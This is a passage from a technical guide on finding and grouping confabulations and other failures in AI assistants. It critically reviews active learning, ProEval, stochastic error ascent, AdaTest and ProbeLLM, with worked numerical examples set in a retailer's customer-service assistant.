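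With least-confidence selection, the classifier caught only 2% of it. Uncertainty-based rules did worse than random sampling. Discriminative active learning reached 55%, with no significant loss in overall performance. It trains a second model to tell labelled items from unlabelled ones, then selects the items that model most confidently identifies as unlabelled, which are the least like anything reviewers have read. The program picks each batch of 100 in 20 small groups and retrains the second model after each group, which helps it avoid filling the batch with similar items.

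This is good evidence that a biased starting sample can stop an uncertainty rule from finding what the sample left out, but the effect depends on the task. When Silcock and Löwe repeated the experiment with news articles, starting with world news and leaving out sport, almost every method recovered the missing group. The hate speech classifiers also remained poor, with fewer than one in five of their flags correct, whichever rule supplied the training examples. The 55% describes what the trained classifier could recognise, not how many hateful comments the selection rule found.

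Novelty rules are also the natural choice for finding unexpected outputs. A team could adapt the method by training the second model to tell the builders' test conversations from live ones. The live conversations it scores as most likely to be live would be those least like anything the builders tested, such as the billing assistant's advice on a tenancy dispute. Many will be harmless. If novelty is unrelated to error in a given system, a batch of 50 novel answers will contain only about one confabulation, the same as a random batch. So it makes sense to judge these reviews partly by the new kinds of behaviour they reveal.

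### Confident errors that no signal flags

The concern that a selection rule will miss some errors predates chatbots. In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost used the phrase "unknown unknowns" for cases in which a classifier is confident but wrong. They pointed out that most active-learning rules look for "known unknowns", cases in which the classifier is unsure. Random checks aren't a practical substitute when the errors are rare. If 0.1% of web pages contain hate speech and a classifier misses 5% of those, reviewers must read about 20,000 random pages to find one it missed.

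They instead paid online workers to submit web pages that the workers thought would fool the classifier, and trusted judges checked the pages. The payment rose with the classifier's confidence in its mistake, to a maximum of 50 cents. An early version failed because workers found it easier to submit harmless pages that the classifier had wrongly flagged, so the researchers created a separate task for the more serious error, which was missing harmful pages.

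In the final version, 27% of submissions to a hate speech classifier exposed an error, compared with 9% of pages that ordinary reviewers checked from a sample spread across the classifier's confidence levels. For a classifier of adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors that the workers found, the classifier had passed the page as harmless with 100% confidence. The comparison slightly favors the workers, because they could search the whole web and discard pages before submitting one. Still, the results suggest that if a company offered its own staff a bonus for finding confabulations with low warning scores, they would find errors that a ranking misses.

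Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, automated the search. They assumed that confident errors cluster together. A classifier trained on black dogs and on white and brown cats may call every white dog a cat, for example. Their program first groups confident predictions with similar features and similar confidence. It then decides which group to sample next by adding a bonus for uncertainty to the share of failures found so far. In a simple form, the score for a group is

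failures found ÷ reviews of the group + √(2 × ln(all reviews) ÷ reviews of the group)

Suppose reviewers have read 20 confident answers about returns and found four confabulations, and read five about warranties and found none. The returns group scores 0.20 + 0.57 = 0.77, and the warranties group scores 0 + 1.13 = 1.13. The program selects another answer about warranties, because five answers without a confabulation are weak evidence that the group is reliable. The researchers' version can also give older results less weight, since reviewing the failures in a group leaves fewer to find.

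Some confident errors are expected and don't reveal a blind spot in the surrogate model. If the model gives each of 100 answers a 5% chance of being confabulated, about five of them should be. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) therefore recommends looking for areas with more errors than the stated confidence implies. Twenty confabulations among those 100 answers would show that the surrogate model underestimates the risk for answers of that kind.

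All these methods need some feature that distinguishes errors from sound answers. Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge that, without one, no learning method can beat a blind search. This is the main argument for reserving some reviews for answers that the program picks at random. Random selection gives every confabulation in the pool some chance of being found, even one that looks exactly like a sound answer.

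Random reviews have only a small chance of catching any particular problem. If 100 of the month's 500 reviews are random, they will contain about two confabulations and have about a 10% chance of including one of the 100 answers affected by the gap in the returns policy. If the gap persists, the chance of finding an example within a year rises to about 70%. But replacing 100 targeted reviews with random ones means finding about 38 fewer confabulations a month, if 40% of targeted reviews find one.

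Spreading the random reviews across topics can raise the chance of finding an error that is concentrated in a small topic. If 100 of a topic's 500 answers are wrong, reviewing one at random has a 20% chance of finding a wrong answer. The team can also use these reviews to estimate the overall confabulation rate if the program records each answer's chance of selection.

### ProEval's search rule

*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which Google DeepMind released in April 2026, uses a single surrogate model both to find failures and to estimate how common they are. *ProEval* gives each test question a score, normally 1 if the system under test fails and 0 if it succeeds. The surrogate model predicts the scores of questions the system has not yet answered.

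The surrogate model is a Gaussian process. For each question it gives a predicted score, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, which measures the uncertainty of the prediction. It also gives a covariance, k, for each pair of questions. A positive covariance means a system that fails one question is more likely to fail the other.

These numbers must be set before testing begins, and ProEval can learn them from other models' results on the same questions. Suppose the retailer is about to test a new version of its assistant, and reviewers have already checked how five earlier versions answered three questions. In the table, 1 means the answer was confabulated.

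| Question about | V1 | V2 | V3 | V4 | V5 | Predicted score (μ) | Variance (σ²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund time | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| Delivery charge | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Warranty length | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.30 |

The predicted score is the average of the five results. To get the variance, the program adds the squared differences from the average and divides by four, one less than the number of versions. For the refund time, the variance is (4 × 0.2² + 0.8²) ÷ 4 = 0.20.

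The search then has two steps:

1. Keep every question for which μ + βσ is at least λ. Here λ is the score that counts as a failure, and β controls how cautious the search is.
2. From the questions that remain, select the one with the highest variance.

Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 0. The refund time (0.8) and the delivery charge (0.6) pass the first step, but the warranty length (0.4) does not. The program then selects the delivery charge because its variance (0.30) is higher than the refund time's (0.20). A greedy search would have selected the refund time, where failure is more likely but the result would give the surrogate model less information.

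The selection depends on β. When β is −0.5, the delivery charge scores 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.33 and drops out of the search, so the program selects the refund time. When β is 0.2, the warranty length scores 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.51 and enters the search, where it ties with the delivery charge.

After each review, the program updates its predictions for the other questions. If a is the question reviewed, y is its score and s² allows for noise in the labels, then for any other question x:

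new μ(x) = μ(x) + [k(x, a) ÷ (k(a, a) + s²)] × [y − μ(a)]

new σ²(x) = σ²(x) − k(x, a)² ÷ (k(a, a) + s²)

Suppose the new version confabulates its answer about the delivery charge. The covariance between that question and the refund time is −0.10, because earlier versions that got the delivery charge right were more likely to get the refund time wrong. If the labels have no noise, the refund time's predicted score falls to 0.8 − (0.10 ÷ 0.30) × 0.4 = 0.67 and its variance falls to 0.17. The refund time still passes the threshold, unlike the warranty length, so the program selects it next. Five earlier versions are far too few for a reliable covariance, but the calculation is the same with more.

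Live customers rarely repeat earlier questions exactly. For new questions, ProEval estimates the covariance from embeddings of their text, assuming that a system that fails on one question will tend to fail on similar ones. It can use the embeddings as they are or first adjust them using earlier test results.

### What the search found

Huang and colleagues tested the search on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 Google model, using two sets of questions. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, and GSM8K has school mathematics problems. The table gives the share of selected or newly written questions that the model got wrong, with a budget of 100 questions per run. Ranges cover the versions with original and adjusted embeddings.

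| How the program chose questions | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice from the pool | 17.3% | 7.0% |
| ProEval's search of the pool | 46–48% | 28–30% |
| New questions, written without guidance | 30.3% | 7.3% |
| New questions, modelled on likely failures | 33.0–40.3% | 20.7–27.7% |
| New questions, modelled on likely failures and given a topic | 26.0–33.0% | 20.7–31.3% |

Searching the existing pool therefore found nearly three times as many failures as random choice on StrategyQA and about four times as many on GSM8K. It also found the first failure sooner, after three or four questions on average, compared with nine to twelve for random choice. However, the failures it found were more alike. They scored 0.70 to 0.75 on a measure of spread across the embedding space, compared with 1.00 for those found by random choice. Selecting the most uncertain question didn't fully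 prevent the search from staying in one area.

For the last three rows, Gemini 3 Pro wrote new questions and supplied the answers. In the guided versions, it received examples that ProEval predicted Gemini 2.5 Flash would fail, and in the final row it also received a topic to encourage variety. Guidance clearly helped with mathematics, but on StrategyQA one guided version did worse than unguided writing (26.0% against 30.3%), and two others reached only 33.0%.

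The poor result may be specific to that pair of models. When five other models wrote the StrategyQA questions, guided writing produced failures 24–43% of the time and unguided writing 7–15%. The failures from Gemini 3 Pro's unguided questions were also much more repetitive, so the raw count overstates how useful those questions were.

A bigger concern with generated questions is how to tell whether the system really failed. The researchers checked 80 of the questions by hand and found that Gemini 3 Pro had answered eight incorrectly. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same wrong answer to five of those eight, so the automatic comparison would have missed those five failures. The researchers therefore conclude that their failure rates are underestimates.

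That conclusion seems too strong, because some questions have no single right answer. One listed failure is on a question about how much of a rug is left over after a designer fits four identical square panels inside its border. The question doesn't give the size of the panels, so it's unfair to count a model's answer as a failure. Outputs chosen from real conversations still need careful labels, but they at least respond to questions that customers asked.

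### Using the same surrogate model to estimate a rate

To estimate a failure rate, ProEval replaces the search rule with one that selects the question whose review would most reduce uncertainty in the average score over all questions, even if the system will probably answer that question correctly.

The variance of the average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by the square of the number of questions. In the three-question example, the covariance is +0.10 between the refund time and the warranty length, −0.10 between the refund time and the delivery charge, and −0.05 between the delivery charge and the warranty length. Each covariance counts twice, once for each order of the pair, so the variance of the average is (0.20 + 0.30 + 0.30 + 2 × (0.10 − 0.10 − 0.05)) ÷ 9, or 0.078. The standard deviation is the square root of this, 0.28, or 28 percentage points.

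If M is the number of questions, reviewing question x reduces this variance by

(sum of x's variance and its covariances with the other questions)² ÷ [M² × (k(x, x) + s²)]

| Question about | Variance plus covariances | Uncertainty in the rate after reviewing it |
|---|---|---|
| Refund time | 0.20 | 24 points |
| Delivery charge | 0.15 | 26 points |
| Warranty length | 0.35 | 18 points |

The program now selects the question about warranty length, which the search for failures excluded. This question is the least likely to reveal a confabulation, but its result is the most informative about the total. The estimated rate starts at 60%, the average of the three predicted scores. It rises to 83% if the new version confabulates about the warranty and falls to 44% if it answers correctly. A greedy search, ProEval's search and ProEval's method for estimating the rate each pick a different question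 from the same table.

Under the rate rule, the reduction in variance depends on the covariances and not on the reviewers' verdicts, so a program can choose the whole batch before anyone reads an answer. This is convenient for the review team, but errors in the original covariances will affect every choice because the program never uses the verdicts to correct its selection.

Huang and colleagues estimated the failure rates of Gemini 2.5 Flash on nine sets of questions, using 1% of each set, typically about 15 questions. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, of the estimates for four of the sets. MMLU here contains law questions, and ToxicChat tests whether a model agrees with people about which messages are toxic.

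| Set | Random sampling | ProEval, using other models' scores | ProEval, using original embeddings | ProEval, using adjusted embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| StrategyQA | 6.2 | 1.1 | 12.8 | 2.2 |
| MMLU | 6.3 | 0.6 | 8.0 | 7.3 |
| ToxicChat | 6.4 | 0.2 | 12.5 | 9.9 |

ProEval beat random sampling on all nine sets when it had other models' scores on the same questions. But it did worse than random sampling when it had only the text of the questions, on seven sets with the original embeddings and on five with the adjusted ones. Some of the differences are small, and the random-sampling figures are averages of only five runs. Even so, the results don't support using the text-based version to estimate a rate without checking it against a random sample.

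The researchers report that ProEval needed 8 to 65 times fewer labels than competing methods to come within one percentage point of the true rate. When it could use other models' scores, it often needed only one or two labels. So few labels can't reveal much about a failure rate by themselves, so nearly all of that accuracy must come from the other models' results. The approach works well when the new system resembles those models.

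Choosing outputs based on other models' scores can go badly wrong when the new system differs from those models. For Gemma 3 12B, a smaller and weaker model than most of the others, this method's estimate of the failure rate on GSM8K was off by 29.8 percentage points, compared with 6.3 for random sampling. In a separate test with only two source models, the error was up to 100 times larger with a poorly chosen pair than with the best pair.

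ProEval is designed to avoid this by grouping models that make similar mistakes on other tests and using only the models in the new system's group. If the group has fewer than three suitable models, it gives no estimate. It gave no estimate in 17 of 78 trials and had an average error of 2.7 points in the other 61. Using all the other models gave an estimate in all 78 trials, with an average error of 2.8 points. Grouping reduced the typical error slightly but did little to prevent large errors.

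### What carries over to confabulation

ProEval counts wrong answers and safety judgements that differ from people's as failures, and it does not label confabulation separately. Many of the wrong answers probably count as confabulation under NIST's broad definition, but a disagreement about whether a message is toxic is a different kind of error. The tests also did not score abstention separately, so they can't show whether the search would find confident falsehoods or mostly questions that a model declines to answer.

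The method doesn't depend on the kind of failure. A team could score a confabulated answer as 1 and a sound answer or an abstention as 0. It could also score answers by the share of claims that reviewers contradict, or by a measure of harm. The prior information would come from reviews of earlier versions of the assistant, which is reasonable as long as the new version fails in similar ways. If the underlying model changes or the company rewrites its documents, it would be safer to choose a larger share of outputs at random at first and check whether the old predictions still hold.

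Gains as large as ProEval's are less certain. In ProEval's tests, 7–17% of randomly chosen questions produced failures, while only 2% of the assistant's answers are confabulated. A fourfold improvement would raise that to 8% of reviewed answers, or 40 confabulations in 500 reviews. The gain could be larger, because rare errors leave more room for improvement, or smaller, because early batches would contain few confabulations to learn from. ProEval also had an answer key for most of its questions, whereas the company's labels would come from people who sometimes disagree.

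The assistant has already answered the customer, so a review team's surrogate model can use the answer, the retrieved documents and the warning signals as well as the question. ProEval's search made little use of this extra information. In their rate estimates, Huang and colleagues did something similar by adding the model's written reasoning to the question. With one way of combining the two, the error fell clearly on five of seven sets, stayed about the same on one and rose on one. They didn't test this in the search for failures, but it is a sensible place to start.

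### Obstacles in practice

Practitioners mostly use the oldest selection rules, despite the many alternatives. Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, surveyed 144 people who work on language technology, 63 of whom had used active learning. The survey collected details of 33 recent projects with human labellers, in which uncertainty sampling was by far the most common rule.

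Respondents considered 91% of the projects successful, but thought active learning itself had been effective in only 67%. When it fell short, they blamed unsuitable tools, the effort of setting it up, poor results and, less often, sampling bias. The most common reason people gave for never having used it was a lack of expertise. A survey in 2009 had found similar complaints about tools and uncertain savings. Since the researchers invited hundreds of people who had published on active learning, the true level of use is probably lower than in the survey. Most of the projects involved training models, so their success rates are weak evidence of how well active learning would find confabulation.

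Because the savings are hard to predict, it makes sense to start small. For one month, a company can have reviewers check some answers ranked highest by a warning signal and others chosen at random, then compare how many confabulations each method finds per hour. If the ranking does well, a more complex surrogate model is worth the trouble only if it finds more per hour. Waiting for the program to update between batches is unlikely to be a problem, since more than half of the survey's respondents would accept a one-day delay.

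Users of active learning named hard cases as their biggest difficulty, and a search for failures sends reviewers more hard cases and more mislabelled examples. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, of 45 examples on which a large model appeared most badly wrong, 75% had the wrong label. This is another reason for a second reader to check flagged answers, especially surprising ones, before the surrogate model learns from them.

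For a batch of 50, a team might reasonably start with 30 answers that have a high predicted chance of confabulation, 10 that are unlike anything reviewers have read, and 10 chosen at random. Limiting how many of the 30 come from any one topic would keep them from becoming repetitive. None of these studies tested such a mixture on confabulation, so the split is a judgement, and the team should revisit it as labels accumulate. If the random answers contain kinds of error that never appear in the other 40, the surrogate model needs better features, and the random share should grow until it has them.

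## Writing new test questions and grouping the failures

To find some failures before customers do, a team has to write its own test questions, because a log contains only questions that customers have already asked. If the retailer starts selling gift cards next month, this month's 100,000 answers can't show whether the assistant invents an expiry date for them. A new assistant has no log. Rare questions are often missing too. A question that accounts for one in 200,000 requests has only about a 39% chance of appearing in a month's log, and if it did appear, reviewers would still have to find its answer among 99,999 others.

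Writing test questions without guidance can waste effort. *From Architecture to Output* (2026), a study of how one false statement leads to others, began with questions the researchers wrote themselves. These produced at most one usable error, so the researchers switched to SimpleQA, which gave them 111. Most methods therefore use the failures found so far to decide what to ask next.

### Stochastic error ascent

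Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, introduced a method they call stochastic error ascent, or SEA. It searches a reference collection for passages that a model gets wrong. Their collection was the English Wikipedia, with 7.1 million articles and 28.8 million paragraphs. The search has six steps:

1. Sample. The program draws 40 paragraphs from 13 broad categories, such as history and health.
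2. Question. GPT-4o reads each paragraph, writes multiple-choice questions with four options, and rewords them, which makes 25 questions per paragraph. The model under test answers without seeing the paragraph.
3. Mark the failures. A paragraph counts as failed if the model gets more than half of its 25 questions wrong. The rewording makes it less likely that one awkward phrase causes the failure.
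4. Retrieve. The program looks for articles whose summaries resemble the failed paragraphs, then for the most similar paragraphs within those articles. It draws 40 of these at random as the next batch.
5. Prune. The program links each failed paragraph to the later ones it led to. If the model's average error on those later paragraphs is below 50%, the program stops using the original as a lead. A paragraph that led to error rates of 80%, 60% and 70% would stay, and one that led to 40% and 30% would go.
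6. Repeat until the budget runs out. The program also removes failed paragraphs from the collection so that the search can't return to them.

In the main experiment, 20 rounds covered 800 paragraphs and 20,000 questions for each model. Song and colleagues tested eight models, all now old, including GPT-4o, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Writing the questions cost about $30 per model, and answering them cost between $0.35 and $48.

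Similarity to earlier failures helped find new ones. When the researchers replaced retrieval with random choice for four of the models, the overall error rate barely rose from round to round. Retrieval without pruning did better, and the full method did best. But a paragraph's text is not enough to predict failure reliably. The researchers trained a small classifier on 4,402 paragraphs to predict whether GPT-4o would fail most of the questions on each one, and it was right at most 68% of the time. A team that used such a classifier as its surrogate model would still need to ask many questions.

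### What SEA's comparisons measure

The closest earlier method, *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024), searches for difficult topics instead of difficult paragraphs. GPT-4 proposes five topics at a time and uses the relevant Wikipedia articles to write 50 questions on each. The model under test answers without the articles. GPT-4 then receives the scores and proposes harder topics. The process runs for eight rounds.

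The feedback made a large difference. Even the most accurate model got 44% of the final history questions wrong, compared with 26% when GPT-4 proposed topics without seeing any scores and 10% on existing exam-style history questions.

Song and colleagues compared the two methods on 2,000 questions from each. Across the eight models, the average error rate was 0.38 on SEA's questions and 0.30 on AutoBencher's. The equal number of questions makes the comparison reasonable, but SEA looks only for errors, while AutoBencher is meant to keep only topics that many people read about. If Song and colleagues left that filter on, part of the gap may be because SEA's questions covered more obscure topics.

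According to the paper, SEA found 40.7 times more errors than Automated Capability Discovery, in which a language model invents tasks from its own knowledge. Both methods had the same budget, but the researchers counted failed paragraphs for SEA and failed tasks for Automated Capability Discovery. A single task may test a whole skill, while three failed paragraphs may be adjacent in one article about a baseball season. Counting failed articles or topics instead would lower SEA's total even if it found exactly the same failures. The ratio is therefore poor evidence that SEA exposes more distinct weaknesses.

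The multiple-choice format also limits what SEA's results can show about confabulation. A model that has to pick one of four options can't decline to answer, so the results don't distinguish a model that lacks the answer from one that is confidently wrong. The model also doesn't have to invent anything, because GPT-4o has already written the false options.

Song and colleagues turned only five of GPT-4o's failed questions into open requests. GPT-4o answered all five falsely, most of them at length. For example, when asked which event had included a photographer's series, it named the 2019 Whitney Biennial and explained how well the work suited that exhibition. According to the source, the event was African Photography Encounters. These results show that such gaps in knowledge can produce confabulation, but five questions are too few to estimate how often.

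Another approach builds test questions from the model's own falsehoods. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) describes a program that extracts possible falsehoods from a model's reasoning and answers, checks each one with a web search, and turns each confirmed falsehood into a multiple-choice question that includes it.

A retailer could run SEA's loop over its own policies, with some changes. The questions should be open-ended and in a customer's words, and the assistant should be free to decline. It should also keep its usual access to the documents, because hiding them would test its memory instead of the service customers get.

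### Tests that a person steers

SEA and AutoBencher both need a source that contains the right answer. When no such source exists, a person can judge each answer instead. Ribeiro and Lundberg introduced AdaTest, a tool for this, in 2022. The user supplies a few tests, and a language model proposes similar ones. The user throws out the invalid tests, marks the others as passed or failed, and files them by topic. The language model uses these decisions to propose more tests that are likely to fail. According to *LLM-based NLG Evaluation* (2024), a survey of evaluation methods, AdaTest made users five to ten times more effective at finding bugs.

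In *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) identified several weaknesses in the tool. Users couldn't tell what the language model treated as "similar", its suggestions were likely to lack variety, and users had to choose between pass and fail even when they were undecided. The researchers' extended version, AdaTest++, lets users ask for tests in plain language. For example, one expert testing a sentiment classifier wanted sentences that were negative overall but included positive words. AdaTest++ also shows the topics covered so far as a tree, with the number of passes and failures in each, and adds a "Not sure" label.

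In user studies, people from industry used AdaTest++ to find failures in 26 topics across GPT-3 and a Microsoft sentiment classifier. The analysis was mainly qualitative and both systems are old, so the studies don't establish how many failures the method would find now. The "Not sure" label would still be useful for the dispute over whether opened headphones are "in resaleable condition", because the tool collects all such cases in one folder where the team can settle them together.

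*AdaT²* (2026) adapts test writing to airline, retail, telecoms and banking assistants that have to follow company rules. It judges a set of tests partly by how many of the explicit boundaries in the rules they cover, and on which sides. For a 30-day returns policy, the two sides would be a customer who asks on day 30 and one who asks on day 31. The evaluation also includes planted policy faults, to see how many the tests catch. A team that counts boundaries this way can see which rules it hasn't tested yet, which a list of failures would not show.

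### Searches that circle one weakness

If a program gets credit only for failures, it has every reason to keep asking the same kind of question. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, measured how much this matters. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that it earns more reward, to train a small "questioner" to ask about photographs. A second model answered, and a third judged whether the question was valid and the answer correct. Leaving aside two scaling factors, the reward for each question was

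reward = (new meaning + new opening) × valid × wrong − invalid

"Valid", "wrong" and "invalid" are each 1 or 0, so a valid question scores 0 if the second model answers it correctly. "New meaning" is 1 minus the question's similarity to the closest earlier failure on the same photograph. "New opening" is 1 ÷ (1 + the number of recorded questions that begin with the same two words).

Suppose a valid question gets a wrong answer, has a similarity of 0.8 to an earlier failure, and begins with "How many", as nine recorded questions do. It earns 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. A failure with a similarity of 0.4 and an unused opening earns 0.6 + 1 = 1.6.

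The table compares several questioners on the same small answering model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Gemini 3 Flash did the final grading. A "skill" is an ability that questions test, such as reading a sign or judging a position, and it counts only if more than 20 questions tested it.

| Questioner | Valid questions | Wrong answers, of valid questions | Skills tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 84% | 32% | 109 |
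| ConMe, an earlier prompting method | 77% | 40% | 107 |
| Trained with the full reward | 83% | 48% | 126 |
| Trained without the two rewards for variety | 90% | 67% | 108 |
| Trained on earlier benchmarks, then with the full reward | 87% | 51% | 109 |

The questioner produced by far the most failures without the rewards for variety, but it did so by repeating a few templates, such as questions beginning "How many". A team that judged searches only by failure rate would pick this version and learn less from it.

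The figures 126 and 109 are the numbers of skills that the questions tested, whether or not the answers were wrong, although the paper's conclusion describes them as numbers of failures. The advantage disappeared when the questioner had first trained on questions from earlier benchmarks. That training raised the failure rate slightly but brought the number of skills back down to 109. The gain in failure rate is more dependable, although the rate fell to 29% with a newer answering model of 8 billion parameters. A larger questioner raised it to 39%.

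SEA's search can also become lopsided. When Song and colleagues started it from random Wikipedia paragraphs instead of spreading the first batch over the 13 categories, six of the ten main topics among the failures were about sport. Part of the reason may be that Wikipedia has many articles on sport. The list would probably mislead anyone who took it as a profile of what the models don't know.

A search can also stop finding failures while many remain. *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (2023) retested a model that AdaTest's developers had tested and repaired until new failures became hard to find. CoDev, a different method that focuses on sentences where two models disagree, quickly found about five more types of bug for each concept the developers had repaired. When a search stops finding failures, it is worth trying another method before concluding that the system is sound.

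### From failures to failure patterns

Engineers with a list of 200 failures need to know which ones share a cause, because one repair may fix all the failures that share it. A failure pattern is a group of related inputs on which a model fails for the same reason.

Sorting by topic isn't enough to find these groups. Suppose the assistant gives some customers the wrong warranty length because a policy file is out of date, and gives others the wrong end date because it miscounts months. Both errors are about warranties, but they need different fixes. The miscounting may also affect return deadlines, which a topic label would put in another group.

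*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combines a search for failures with a way of grouping them. The search starts from existing benchmark questions that the tested model got wrong, and adds new questions in two ways. In a "macro" step, a language model sees examples of the topics covered so far and writes a question on a different one. In a "micro" step, the language model changes names or details in an earlier question. The program chooses which question to build on using much the same formula as Lakkaraju and colleagues used to choose groups. The model that writes the questions can run code and search the web to check its answer key.

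The grouping then takes three steps:

1. Describe each error. GPT-5.2 compares the wrong answer with the correct one and writes what went wrong. The program makes an embedding from the question and this description together, so two failures end up close if they involve similar mistakes as well as similar subjects.
2. Find the groups. A clustering algorithm looks for places where many failures lie close together and leaves out isolated ones.
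3. Describe each group. A language model reads a few typical failures and a few from the edge of the group. Next to each edge case is the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly. If the assistant miscounts months only when the period runs past December, these pairs should reveal it.

In one pattern, the model made a small error early in a long calculation on 32-bit numbers, such as shifting the digits one place too far, and carried it through every later step. It often wrote a check that contradicted its own working but still gave the final value with confidence, which counts as confabulation under NIST's broad definition.

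ProbeLLM produced more and smaller groups than the same clustering method found among failures on existing benchmarks.

| Tested model | Groups from benchmarks | Average size | Groups from ProbeLLM | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | 30 | 10 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 60 | 19 | 13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 114 | 11 | 14 |
| Ministral 14B | 6 | 25 | 18 | 11 |

A group of 11 similar failures is easier to investigate than a group of 114. But more groups don't necessarily mean more causes of failure. The micro step is designed to write near copies of earlier questions, and these tend to form tight groups whatever the model's weaknesses are.

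Between 32% and 51% of failures fitted no group in the five models for which the paper reports this figure. The researchers also tried different settings of the clustering algorithm. Pairs of failures that shared a group under at least one setting did so under 55% to 82% of settings on average, depending on the model. The exact number of patterns therefore depends partly on the settings.

The best evidence that the groups are meaningful is a test in which five annotators each saw sets of five failures, four from one group and one from another, and had to pick the one that didn't belong. They succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They also rated the written descriptions between 4.3 and 4.5 out of 5 for accuracy, detail and usefulness.

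The number of failure patterns is an imperfect measure of progress, because a clustering algorithm will usually find fewer groups when it has fewer failures to sort. Huang, Jiang and colleagues report that the number fell from 16 for GPT-3.5 to 5 for GPT-5.2, while the error rate on generated questions fell from 75% to 29%. The count also depends on which model writes the questions. In another experiment, GPT-5.2 had 10 patterns rather than 5 when either Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Llama 3.3 70B wrote them. A team comparing two versions of an assistant should keep the question writer and the clustering settings the same.

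### Finding the rest of a known pattern

Once reviewers suspect a failure pattern, they can use active learning to find other failures that fit it. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) calls such a pattern a "slice" and gives an example from GPT-5. The model wrongly placed Montreal further north than London, perhaps because it associates cold places with the north. A program might then suggest asking whether someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go north or south. GPT-5 wrongly answered "South", and a person could label the two errors as belonging together. After each label, the program refits a classifier that predicts which other items belong to the group.

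The actual experiment was simpler than this example. The researchers took online comments that people had already sorted into categories and trained classifiers to recognise one category at a time from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. For the category "disagree", which reflects how readers reacted to a comment, the best classifier reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 labels out of a possible 12,504.

The result from using 2% of the labels is hard to judge because the paper doesn't give the share of comments that belong to the category. If 20% do, a classifier that always answers "no" is 80% accurate and finds none of them. For a search, the share of the group that the program found and the share of its selections that were right would be more useful than accuracy. The experiment also didn't test whether a program can discover a new group, because people had defined the categories beforehand.

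Some groups are much easier to learn than others. A simpler classifier needed only a few hundred labels to recognize comments about women or Christians, which tend to share particular words, but it barely improved on "disagree" and "sad" with fewer than 1,000. By analogy, invented return deadlines should be fairly easy to collect, while answers that read too much into a vague policy would probably take many more labels.

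Uncertainty sampling did better on the "disagree" category than random choice or rules that favour variety, including discriminative active learning. Silcock and Löwe found the opposite in their search for hate speech, but their starting examples left out part of what they were looking for. Uncertainty sampling is a sensible way to find more examples of a pattern that the starting examples represent well, but a poor way to find what they omit.

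A team can also test its explanation for a pattern of errors by writing new questions that fit the pattern. *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) includes a prompt that has GPT-6.2 Sol turn a reasoning error into a new question about the smallest step that went wrong. The new question must supply all the other facts and have a single short answer. If the assistant gives the wrong end date for an 18-month warranty, the question might be "Which month comes 18 months after March 2026?" If the assistant correctly answers September 2027, it more likely erred in finding or reading the policy than in counting months.

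### Faulty questions and answer keys

When a program writes both the question and the answer, a mistake in either can look like a failure of the tested system. In AutoBencher, people found errors in 5% of the answer keys, with rates from 3% in mathematics and economics to about 7% in science. In ProbeLLM's audit, annotators judged 93.6% of the keys correct, leaving 6.4% wrong or doubtful.

Error rates like these are a serious problem when the tested system is good, but do little harm when it is weak. If a program writes 1,000 questions and 64 have a wrong answer key, an assistant that fails 2% of the time will get about 19 of the 936 sound questions wrong. Nearly all of the 64 faulty questions will also count as failures, because the assistant's correct answers won't match the key. More than three-quarters of the recorded failures would then be false, compared with only about 6% for an assistant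 that fails half the time.

Some of ProbeLLM's own results may reflect this problem. The table shows average error rates on questions from two different writers.

| Tested model | Questions by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Questions by Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 32% | 46% |
| Ministral 8B | 55% | 61% |

Llama 3.3 70B is the weaker model, yet its questions produced more failures in all four cases. Huang, Jiang and colleagues take the results as a sign that the method works with any question writer. A simpler explanation is that the weaker model made more mistakes in its questions and answer keys. The published audit gives only overall figures, so it can't show which explanation is right.

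SEA also reports a result that is hard to explain. When Song and colleagues took 1,000 questions that GPT-4o had got wrong and gave it the relevant text, it still answered only 28.6% correctly, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. They conclude that the model relied on its memory and ignored the text. That would be surprising on such a scale, because GPT-4o can easily find a stated fact in a short passage. Wrong answer keys, the wrong passage or a scoring fault could produce the same figure, although five students checked 1,000 random questions against their source paragraphs and found every answer correct.

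The students' check makes widespread errors in the answer keys less likely, because a random sample probably included several hundred questions that the tested model had failed. It doesn't rule out the other two explanations. Reading 50 of the questions that GPT-4o failed even with the text would have been an easy way to find out which explanation was right.

Judging whether an answer is wrong can be unreliable too. For the questions about photographs, people agreed with 80% of Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts on whether a question was valid and 75% of its verdicts on whether the answer was a failure. In ProbeLLM's audit, people agreed with the automatic judge every time, probably because both could see a reference answer.

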